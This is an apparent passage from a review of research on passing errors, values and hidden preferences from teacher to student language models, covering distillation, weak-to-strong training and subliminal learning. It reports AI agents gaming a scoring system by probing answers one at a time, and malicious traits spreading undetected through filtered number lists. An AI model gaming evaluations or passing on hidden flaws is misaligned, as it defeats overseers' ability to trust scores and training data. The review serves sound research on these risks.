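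Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026), a controlled study of ordinary distillation, seems to show the opposite. It covered more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. The students were the same size as the teacher or smaller, and they learned from correct labels as well as from the teacher's probabilities.

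The researchers compared each student with two kinds of control: a model trained without a teacher, and a model distilled in the same way from a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability. They then measured how much a real teacher increased agreement, separately for the questions that teacher had answered correctly and the ones it had got wrong.

When a teacher had a clear effect, it usually increased the student's agreement with its wrong answers more than with its right ones. The gap was largest for a small language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Distillation from a teacher of the same size raised agreement by up to about 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by slightly more than 2 where it was right.

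Part of this difference follows from the use of correct labels. Where the teacher is right, the correct labels already teach the same answer, so a control student will often agree with the teacher anyway. The teacher makes a distinctive contribution mainly where it departs from those labels. The formula for training shows how. If α is the weight on the teacher, the student's target for a wrong answer is

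target = α · teacher's probability for that answer

Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 40%. With α at 0.5, the student's targets are 30% for the wrong answer and 70% for the right one, so the student learns the right answer. With α at 0.9, the targets are 54% and 46%, and the student learns the teacher's mistake.

Mason-Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with a mistake they planted. They trained a teacher on a copy of the Shakespeare text in which "tha" replaced every "the", distilled that teacher into students, and counted the models' completions of words beginning with "th".

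| Model | Weight on the teacher | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | – | 454 | 285 |
| Control trained without a teacher | – | 106 | 665 |
| Student | 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student | 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student | 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The experiment had no unaltered teacher for comparison. If we use the control instead, the students' retention of the "tha" habit is about 0 at the lowest weight, 0.27 at the middle weight and 0.95 at the highest. A simple, arbitrary habit can therefore pass to a student almost completely, but a strong enough competing signal can erase it.

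Some teachers had little or no measurable effect. In one image experiment, a smaller student showed no reliable sign of its teacher's influence when the teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly. When the researchers trained teachers of that kind on altered images, so that they fitted the labels less closely, same-sized students copied far more of their errors. A teacher that repeats the correct labels on the training data gives its student little else to learn. Similarly, a teacher's values can reach the student through its answers only if the answers express them.

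The researchers also varied the width of the Shakespeare students from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. Over that range, agreement with the teacher's correct answers grew by a factor of about 2.4, and agreement with its wrong answers by a factor of more than five. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because none of these students was larger than its teacher. Below the teacher's size, extra capacity may help a student reproduce the teacher's errors. The 2023 students also had extensive pretraining, which gave them alternatives to their teachers' errors.

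### The argument that simple values persist

None of these experiments changed a teacher's values, and none of the theorems is about values. The following argument extends the findings about mistakes to values, and it is an inference:

1. A student tends to drop errors it cannot predict and keep those that follow a pattern it can learn easily.
2. A value can be such a pattern. A frank teacher, for instance, leans the same way in thousands of answers on unrelated subjects.
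3. If the teacher is consistent, few of its other answers contradict the value, so the student can adopt it without getting those answers wrong.
4. The value should therefore persist in a larger student, even if many of the teacher's factual mistakes do not.

The third step gives values an advantage that the film-review rule lacked. Similar reviews carried conflicting labels, which pushed the student away from that rule. A teacher that is frank about everything creates no such conflict. But if the teacher is frank about essays and flatters people about their business plans, its examples do conflict, and the student may settle somewhere between frankness and flattery.

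#### Systematic patterns are not always copied

The first step is too strong if it means that every systematic pattern persists. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied teachers that had learned a misleading association. A familiar example is an image classifier that recognises cows partly by the pasture behind them, and so does badly on a cow in a desert. The students were image models that performed better than their teachers but were not always larger.

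The researchers prove that, in a simplified model, the student improves on a biased teacher if it has enough examples and if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are as common in its training data as they were in the teacher's. The student improves because it represents the animal and the background more separately than the teacher does. If the share of unusual cases differs between the two datasets, the gain shrinks and can disappear.

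Experiments on four sets of images were consistent with this. Surprisingly, when the teacher was biased, giving its student a more balanced set of images reduced the student's advantage. This is probably because a balanced set contains more of the unusual cases, which a biased teacher labels worst.

A teacher's consistent bias can fade if the student represents the problem better, and the choice of training examples affects how much of the bias the student learns. The same could apply to a value. A student trained mostly on arithmetic questions would get few examples of its teacher's frankness, even if frankness is easy to learn.

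#### More capacity does not guarantee copying

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. The projection example predicts the opposite, because a more flexible student would keep more of its teacher's error. If the student could reach every point on the graph, it would move to (3, 4) and copy the teacher completely.

If students resist their teachers' factual mistakes because pretraining favours the truth, as EleutherAI suggested, values may have less protection than facts. Pretraining text mostly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, which would help a student resist a teacher that answers Sydney. The same text contains both blunt and flattering replies to bad poems and strongly favours neither, so the teacher's examples may determine which kind the student tends to give. This supports the argument for persistence, but only for values on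 which the student has no firm tendency of its own.

#### Data and training time are limited

A student that trains briefly may never learn everything it could represent, which would favour simple values over complicated mistakes. Students learned the errors on the longest questions sooner than they learned a real teacher's errors, so at some point in training a student may have picked up its teacher's general manner but few of its mistakes. A developer could look for that point by measuring both a value and a set of known errors throughout training.

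However, the errors on the longest questions were as frequent as a real teacher's, so the student saw many of them. A value that matters in one conversation out of 10,000 gives the student far fewer examples. Even a very simple value, such as never helping to forge a prescription, could have almost no effect on the student after a short training run.

#### The student may already lean the other way

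In the linear theory, a contrary tendency in the student does not reduce retention. Li and Cai assume that the student starts from zero, but they note that any other starting point adds a fixed offset to what it learns. Retention compares the treated student with a control student that started from the same point, so the offset cancels out. If both students began as flatterers, both would end up more flattering than they otherwise would, but the frank teacher would make the same difference.

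Language models are not linear, and a strong existing tendency can change how much they learn as well as where they end up. For example, an on-policy student that almost never writes frank answers gives its teacher few chances to reward them. Elasticity, a model's tendency to return towards its pretraining behaviour when later training disturbs it, could also reduce retention.

#### Values have exceptions

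The second step of the argument depends on values being simple, and some are simpler than others. A good adviser might be frank about a business plan but gentle with someone who has just lost a parent. The student could quickly learn to be frank but miss the exception, especially if the exception is rare in the training data. It might also learn something that merely accompanies the value. If the teacher's frank answers are usually short, the student could become curt without becoming more honest.

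Average scores could easily hide this. Suppose 2% of test questions come from people in grief, and the teacher is gentle with all of them but the student is blunt. The student's overall frankness would differ from its teacher's by only two percentage points, even though it had lost the exception completely.

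## Are judgements of value passed on as well as facts?

The argument that simple values persist rests on experiments on factual mistakes. Other researchers have trained students on labels that are value judgements, such as which of two replies is better or whether an excuse is valid. In most of these experiments, the student only has to predict the judgement. A model that correctly labels an excuse as invalid might still make that excuse on a user's behalf, so good predictions show that the student knows what people value, but not that it will act on those values.

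Unless the text gives a different order, the teachers below are smaller than their students.

### Predicting which reply people prefer

Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each example contained a conversation, two possible replies and a human rater's choice between them. The model gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores determines its prediction:

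probability that people prefer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives B about 88%. Training otherwise followed the same three steps as on the language tasks.

Students usually closed only about 10% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. On the language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half.

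Overfitting to the teacher explains only part of this. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the language tasks.

A bigger factor may have been that the student could not readily tell good replies from bad ones. The researchers gave it extra training in predicting the text of the conversations and replies, using a mix of good and bad replies with no labels showing which ones people had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When training was also stopped at the ideal point, PGR reached 30 to 40%. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned something about quality from the text itself.

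This fits the idea that a student depends most on its teacher where it has no firm tendency of its own. It also suggests that a teacher's influence can weaken because the student becomes more familiar with the subject, even if no one corrects the labels.

Burns and colleagues list as an open question why results for preferences differ from those for the language tasks. One possible explanation is that raters' choices are partly arbitrary. If raters tend to favour long replies, for example, the ceiling model can learn this from their choices. But a teacher that has not learned this tendency cannot pass it on, and the student is unlikely to infer it from pretraining.

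### Questions about right and wrong

Four of the 22 language datasets in the 2023 experiments come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. The deontology questions give a situation or request followed by an excuse, and the model decides whether the excuse is valid. The virtue questions pair a short scene with a judgement of the person in it, which may or may not fit. In the justice questions, the model decides whether a statement is just. The fourth dataset covers utilitarianism.

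For confidentiality, Burns and colleagues replaced dataset names with numbers in their charts, so readers cannot tell how students did on the ethics questions. Those results appear only in the median over all 22 tasks.

Another of their experiments is slightly more relevant. They put five labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, and averaged the results over seven tasks, including justice, deontology and virtue. For the largest models, five correct examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning. Labels from a small teacher gave worse results, but the largest students prompted with them still matched or outperformed students fine-tuned on such labels. Five examples are too few to teach a moral outlook, so they probably just showed the model which kind of judgement the researchers wanted.

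EleutherAI did name its datasets when it repeated the experiments. On three of the four ETHICS datasets, the teacher, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which left almost no errors to copy or correct. Such high scores from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters suggest that the questions were very easy in this form, perhaps because some pattern gave away the answers. On the fourth dataset, the student outperformed its teacher.

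These datasets therefore reveal little about whether a larger student inherits a smaller teacher's moral errors.

### Drawing preferences out of the student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues also studied preferences between replies, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. In this Anthropic study, two researchers spent a week refining earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a total cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student judged replies almost as well as if it had trained on people's choices.

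Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | What it does with the teacher's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Favours labels that match a pattern in the student's internal activity | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Weighs each label against the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student represents them | 0.75 |
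| MDL Curriculum | Starts with the teacher's most confident labels, then adds the rest | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Has students relabel the data, then softens labels that seem to be noise | 0.62 |

The method at the top of the table first shows the untrained student each pair of replies in both orders. It then searches the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a signal that sorts the two replies the same way whichever comes first. This signal divides replies into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is better, so the method decides that by a majority of the teacher's labels.

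The student then trains mostly on examples where the internal signal and the teacher agree. A final stage tries small random changes to the student's parameters and favours those that make its verdicts more confident and consistent. The method repeats the whole process 16 times and combines the resulting students' predictions.

EM Posterior instead estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. Suppose the untrained student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples of this kind, Bayes' rule gives

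probability that B is better = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

and the new label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the result is about 0.79, and the label favours B. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its improved predictions then help to correct the labels again.

Both methods achieve a high PGR by relying on preferences that the student already has. Like the confidence loss, they could therefore remove a teacher's values along with its mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not test a teacher with a deliberately unusual preference.

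The figure of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search. Some agents exploited this by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating.

Testing the methods on new data gives a better indication of how well they work. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code. Because these tasks have correct answers, the results show that a method can carry over to new data but don't establish whether a preference can.

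Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, which is within chance variation. The base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect this happened because they asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

### From judging replies to writing them

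A reward model only judges. To see what a small teacher's preferences do to a larger student's own writing, Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a teacher with just 125 million parameters. They trained it on a public dataset of human choices between replies, based on which was more helpful and harmless. To label a new pair, they scored each reply by how much this training had changed its probability:

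score = β · log(probability after training ÷ probability before)

where β is a positive constant. A reply that became three times as probable therefore beats one that became twice as probable, even if the teacher would still write the second one more often.

The students came from four model families and had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They learned to make the teacher's preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Control students learned in the same way from human choices between the same pairs. Tao and Li then scored replies from all the students with a large reward model. The tiny teacher's students did about as well as the controls, and sometimes better. When GPT-4 compared the two groups' replies to 100 prompts, each group won about half the time.

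The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result looks much better than the 10% recovery in the 2023 experiments. Burns and colleagues counted how often a student predicted individual choices, whereas Tao and Li measured the overall quality of what it wrote. A teacher can misjudge many pairs of similar replies and still consistently favour polite, useful ones. Tao and Li's analysis supports this explanation. The teacher tended to agree with people when one reply was clearly better and was unsure when the two were similar. When it contradicted the human choice, its preferred reply was the better one nearly half the time.

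The size of the teacher made little difference. A student with 1.3 billion parameters did about equally well with teachers of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smallest teacher sometimes outperformed GPT-4, which had been given instructions but not trained on the human choices.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to pass on a broad preference for helpful and harmless replies. But because the teacher's preferences were much the same as the human raters', the experiment cannot show whether a student would adopt a preference specific to its teacher.

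In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series. They trained a teacher on inoffensive continuations of web text, then trained a student on continuations the teacher wrote. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 1. The teacher averaged 0.259, the student 0.222, and a larger model trained directly on the original inoffensive text 0.200.

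The student thus closed 63% of the gap by the usual formula. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share left open. On a separate task, recognising unsafe requests, the student closed only 18% of the gap. The study does not report how toxic the larger model was before training or after learning from an ordinary teacher, so this teacher may have contributed little to its lower toxicity score. The results therefore do not establish that inoffensiveness passes from a smaller model to a larger one more easily than the ability to spot danger.

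### Fairness and robustness

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher certain traits and compared its student with an ordinary teacher's student, which is close to the design needed to measure retention. In the main experiments, the teacher was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and the student was a Pythia model with 410 million.

For fairness, the models read records from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the sexes in the share of people that the model predicted to be high earners:

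unfairness = share of men predicted to be high earners − share of women predicted to be high earners

If a model predicts a high income for 22% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness score is 5 percentage points. A score of zero is called demographic parity.

Parity is different from accuracy, because a perfectly accurate model would count as unfair if more men than women in the records really were high earners. A developer who asks for parity is therefore making a value judgement, which may conflict with the data. To train for fairness, the researchers added a penalty for any statistical link between a person's sex and the model's prediction.

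They also tested two kinds of robustness, which are closer to skills than to values. One was recognising whether a film review was positive after its style had changed, for example into Shakespearean English. The other was resistance to deliberate attacks, such as typing errors or substituted words chosen to mislead the model. The fourth trait was privacy, meaning the model does not reveal its training data.

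The study compared three conditions: special training for neither model, for the teacher only, and for both. The table shows when the student did better than its teacher.

| Trait | No special training | Teacher only | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to changes of style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

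Fairness can pass from teacher to student even if the student is no fairer than the teacher. When only the teacher had fairness training, its student was fairer than the ordinary teacher's student, but not fairer than its own teacher. The first comparison is the relevant one for persistence. The student had no fairness training of its own, so at least some of the teacher's fairness passed on through the labels.

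Robustness to attacks followed a similar pattern. Special training raised the teacher's accuracy under attack from 71% to 78%. The specially trained teacher's student was also more accurate under attack than the ordinary teacher's student, but it did not surpass 78%.

A student outscoring its teacher is also not enough to show that the teacher's robustness persisted. When only the teacher was trained to handle changes of style, it scored 72% and its student scored 75%. But students outperformed their teachers on this test even when neither model had special training, so the 3-point lead may reflect the larger model's greater ability.

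The results were best when both models had special training. Across the experiments, unfairness fell by as much as 3 percentage points, or 60%, and accuracy on the main task fell by no more than 1.5%. The method is practical for developers, but the results are weaker evidence about whether students inherit values from their teachers. The study did not pair a specially trained student with an ordinary teacher, so the teacher's contribution cannot be separated from the effect of the student's own training.

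Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried the confidence loss. Students tended to do worse as the weight on their own predictions approached 1, and the researchers chose values between 0.1 and 0.3, well below the 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students. A low weight makes sense if the goal is to keep something the teacher has and the student lacks.

The patterns mostly held for other model sizes, including students with 1 billion parameters and, for fairness and robustness, 6.9 billion. The exception was that students of a 70-million-parameter teacher no longer surpassed it in robustness to attacks, even when both teacher and student had special training.

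*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied ordinary distillation, where the teacher is at least as large as the student, and found that training against bias often transfers poorly. "Bias" here means relying on misleading shortcuts, such as assuming that two questions mean the same thing because they share many words. Students usually relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and the difference was smallest when the two models were similar in size.

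The same may not happen when the student is larger than its teacher. A small student may lack the capacity to represent the problem as its teacher does, but a larger one probably has it. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, where the student is the stronger model, similarity has the opposite effect. The student's advantage over a biased teacher grows as the two models' features become less alike.

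### Why privacy did not pass on

To test privacy, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained models on emails from the energy company Enron, then gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how much of the continuation it reproduced. The teacher's privacy training limited how much any single email could affect its parameters and added random noise. This reduced the share of text that the researchers could extract from 18% to 14% for the teacher, but only from 45% to 44% for its student.

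Dividing the student's 1-point change by the teacher's 4-point change gives a retention of 0.25. Both changes are so small that the exact figure means little. Giving the student its own privacy training had a much larger effect, reducing its rate to 26%, still well above the teacher's 14%.

This is because extraction depends on what a model has memorised from its own training data. The teacher and student trained on different emails, and the researchers tested the student on the emails it had trained on. Larger models also tend to memorise more. Privacy training had changed how the teacher learned from its emails, but the teacher's outputs could not make the student learn from other emails in the same way.

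If a teacher declines to disclose personal information, such as someone's phone number, its answer demonstrates the refusal, and a student can learn to refuse too. But the student might still have memorised the number.

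## Can a preference pass upward through data that never mentions it?

In the experiments on fairness and on choices between replies, the teacher's labels were obviously connected to the trait they passed on, but subliminal learning needs no such connection. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a chat model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

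The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems. A teacher with malicious tendencies passed them on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models could not reliably detect the hidden trait in the data.

If preferences could pass upward this way, a small model could give a larger one both its good values and its hidden flaws through data that nobody would think to check. But Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 model, and transfer between different GPT models also failed. A larger student is always a different base model from its teacher, so these results seemed to rule out upward transfer.

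### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and learning to like owls moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On an unrelated prompt, such as a list of numbers, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd. Here J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter moves slightly. The student then takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

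s = η · JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = η · dᵀJᵀJd = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the student never moves against the teacher's change.

If the teacher acquired the trait from one training step on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl", then d is the direction that makes this sentence more probable fastest. Any step with a positive product with d also makes it more probable, at least to a first approximation.

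If a model has only two parameters, and the teacher's first has risen by 1 while its second is unchanged, then d = (1, 0). If J = (1, 2), the teacher's output on the number prompt has risen by 1, and with η at 0.1 the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). The student's first parameter has moved in the same direction as the teacher's, but its second has also changed. Cloud and colleagues mention that a student of an owl-loving teacher might similarly start to like other birds too. If J were (0, 2) instead, the teacher's change would not affect its output on the number prompt, and the student would learn nothing.

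The guarantee is weak because it only rules out movement in the wrong direction, and Cloud and colleagues say they would not have predicted their results from it. It also assumes that each model takes a single small step and that the student sees the teacher's full outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to longer training. Part of the push in the right direction remains, but the parameters drift and the teacher's other training examples interfere, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

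Even a very slight push can add up over many training steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes students that learned to recognise handwritten digits by matching a teacher's auxiliary outputs, which do not stand for any digit. Training moved the students in a direction that helped them recognise digits on 78% of steps. The average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 means exactly the same direction, yet the students reached 55% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

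None of this covers a larger student. If the teacher has 160 million parameters and the student has 410 million, d and s are lists of different lengths, and their product does not exist. What two models can share is a vocabulary of tokens, so we can compare their outputs instead. To a first approximation, the teacher's trait changes the student's liking for owls, relative to a control student, by

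η · (J_S g) · (J_T d)

where J_S and J_T are the tables for student and teacher, and g is the direction in which the student's own liking for owls grows fastest. The second bracket is how the teacher's number predictions changed when it came to like owls. The first is how the student's number predictions would change if it came to like them.

These patterns match in two copies of one model, so the product is again a squared length, but in different models it can be positive, zero or negative. Upward transfer is so possible only if liking owls happens to change the two models' number predictions in similar ways.

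### Number lists from a smaller model

Tang and colleagues tested this with different sizes of Pythia, a set of open base models trained on the same data. Base models do not answer questions, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", with "dog". The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of the results. The researchers measured transfer as the probability that the student gave to "dog" after 50 new openings, minus the probability from a control student trained on lists that the teacher had continued before its fine-tuning.

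Because transfer between different models might be rare, the researchers trained 9,600 students across the two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, with many combinations of training settings. Of these, 1,703 students (about 18%) scored higher than every control for the same pair of models, whereas chance would rarely produce more than about 400. Their median gain was 1.9 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 35.3 points.

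Those figures combine transfer from smaller to larger models with transfer from larger to smaller ones, and the figures for identical models also include cats, lions and pigs. The table covers only dogs and separates the two directions. It also includes Tang and colleagues' test of a 1-billion-parameter student from another family, OLMo.

| Teacher → student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
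|---|---|---|---|
| Same 160M model | 96% | 49.0 | 98.9 |
| Two 160M models with different starting points and data order | 14% | 5.6 | 61.1 |
| 160M → 410M, same data order | 18% | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 160M → 410M, different data order | 20% | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| 410M → 160M, same data order | 31% | 3.6 | 44.8 |
| 410M → 160M, different data order | 11% | 4.0 | 37.1 |
| Pythia 160M → OLMo 1B | 16% | 2.1 | 10.9 |

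Preferences did transfer upward, but the effect was tiny. Fine-tuned teachers of this kind almost always complete the sentence with their animal, so even for successful students, a gain of 1 percentage point means a retention of about 0.01. Before training, the models gave each test animal a probability of roughly 0.1% to 2.6%, so an extra point is noticeable but would rarely change the student's answer.

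Most of the loss seems to come from using a different model rather than a larger one. Transfer already fell sharply between two models of the same size with different random starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data. Averaged over all students, including the unsuccessful ones, transfer did not differ significantly between the upward and downward directions.

Tang and colleagues found that a shared initialization increases transfer between Pythia models but is not necessary for it. Among OLMo models that differed in their pretraining text, a shared initialization made no detectable difference. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their initial parameters because otherwise they would not link the same biases to the same small changes in the numbers.

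#### What the numbers carry

Part of the signal can be as simple as number frequency. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. The new lists kept nothing else from the teacher, such as the order of its numbers, but they still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Teacher and student were the same model in these tests.

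*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer. A larger student can easily learn that some numbers are common, but to acquire the preference it must also connect those numbers with dogs in roughly the way its teacher does, and the lists don't teach that connection.

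### When the teacher shares its probabilities

Upward transfer was much stronger when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. For this test, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that treated the popularity of bears as common knowledge. One document describes a town's autumn festival and mentions in passing that bear-shaped lanterns are the children's favourite.

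Each student then received the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and wrote its own continuation. The researchers excluded continuations that mentioned bears or other animals. At every position in the remaining continuations, they trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This combines on-policy and soft-label distillation. Control students learned from teachers whose documents did not mention animals.

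Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, about as well as to another copy of itself. Across all sizes and families, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least 1 billion parameters. Pythia-160M also acquired little of the preference from Pythia-410M. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher had more effect than one built from the student's own base model, so sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

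#### The word "bear" was still in the training signal

The text never mentioned bears, but the student could still learn about them from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student writes "We walked into the forest and saw a small cabin". After "saw a", the teacher also assigns some probability to "bear" as the next word, and a bear-loving teacher assigns a higher one. Training raises the student's probability of "bear" to match.

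Tang and colleagues used a version of distillation that keeps only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. With K set to 10, the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M about twice as strongly as in the other direction. They then removed 43 tokens covering the names of ten animals from the calculation, so that the student no longer learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for those names. This eliminated almost all of the transfer from the smaller model to the larger one. When teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, transfer also fell sharply, but some remained.

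This suggests that the preference reached the larger model mostly through the names. The transfer that remained between identical models may be subliminal in the stricter sense, although the researchers note that other bear-related tokens could have carried the preference. The removal test covered only one pair with a smaller teacher and a larger student, so it does not show what carried the preference to the models with 1 billion parameters or more.

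For values, the distinction may matter less than for animals. A teacher's frankness would probably change the probabilities it assigns to many words, such as "unfortunately" and "however", across all kinds of text. A developer who distils the full probabilities (soft labels) would pass on those changes whether or not the text is about honesty, and could not remove them by deleting a short list of names. This makes soft labels a better way to pass a value to a larger student, but they could pass on a hidden flaw just as easily.

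#### Why the smallest model taught better than it learned

The formula for different models gives the same product when teacher and student swap roles and the prompts stay the same, so it does not explain why Pythia-160M passed its preference to models that could pass almost nothing back.

Tang and colleagues suggest that transmitting a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. They saved copies of 160-million-parameter models at different points in their 143,000 steps of pretraining. Teachers built from copies saved after 2,000 steps could pass the preference to students from much later in training. Later teachers had stronger preferences, but passed almost nothing to students saved after 2,000 steps. A student may need to learn a good deal about language before it can respond to the teacher's signal, which would favour a larger student with thorough pretraining. But this cannot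 be the whole explanation, because the finished Pythia-160M did learn from a teacher built on itself.

How a teacher acquired its preference also affects how much of it the student acquires. In tests where both models were Pythia-160M, the researchers moved the sentences about bears from the end of each document to the beginning. The teachers' preference for bears was about as strong as before, but their students acquired much less of it. Documents in the first person produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer. Two small models could therefore score the same on a test of values and still have different effects on a larger student.

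### Why other studies found no transfer between models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the effect should be specific to one model. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The team calculated theirs as the difference between a chat model's average internal activity with and without an instruction to love a certain animal.

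Adding the vector to the model without the instruction produced number lists that passed on the preference. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher eliminated nearly all the transfer. Students developed a closely matching vector during training, and cancelling it removed more than half of their new preference.

This also helps explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer best when the animal's vector strongly changed the model's stated favourite. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the favourite and the preference did not transfer.

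On this account, a vector makes the model talk about cats, for example, and also changes unrelated outputs in ways specific to that model. A student with the same internal structure can recover the vector from those changes, but a different model cannot, because the two patterns in the formula do not match.

Blank and colleagues tested whether steering one model towards a trait made it better at predicting numbers generated by another model with the same trait, but they did not train a student on a different model's output. Steering OLMo-3-7B made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. Steering did help between two versions of OLMo-3-7B with different post-training, so closely related models may share enough structure for some transfer.

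Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student from a different model family in *Beyond Owls*. They taught a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. Another copy of the Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting. A Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. The teacher was slightly larger than the Nemotron student, and the trait was a skill rather than a preference.

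These failures are compatible with the small transfer between Pythia models, because the studies differ in several ways at once:

- **Sensitivity.** Tang and colleagues read exact probabilities from thousands of students and looked for the few that had changed. Blank and colleagues measured how often students named the animal in reply to 50 questions. If each question has one reply, a gain of 1 point is half a reply, so a study of that kind would probably miss an effect as small as the upward one.
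- **Length of training.** Transfer between different Pythia models was still rising after 20 passes through the data, when training stopped. Blank and colleagues mostly used two passes. Tang and colleagues could detect some transfer much earlier, but their strongest results came from long runs.
- **Type of model.** Tang and colleagues used base models, whereas Blank and colleagues used chat models. A chat model sees special markers around each message, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect can depend on them. When students trained with an empty system prompt, the signal was concentrated on these markers, and it vanished when training omitted them.
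- **Similarity.** The two Pythia sizes share their pretraining data and divide text into tokens in the same way. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 come from different developers. A developer passing values up its own model family would be closer to the Pythia case.
- **Soft or hard labels.** The failed transfers from GPT-4.1 nano and from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model used text that the teacher had written. The strong upward results used the teacher's full probabilities.

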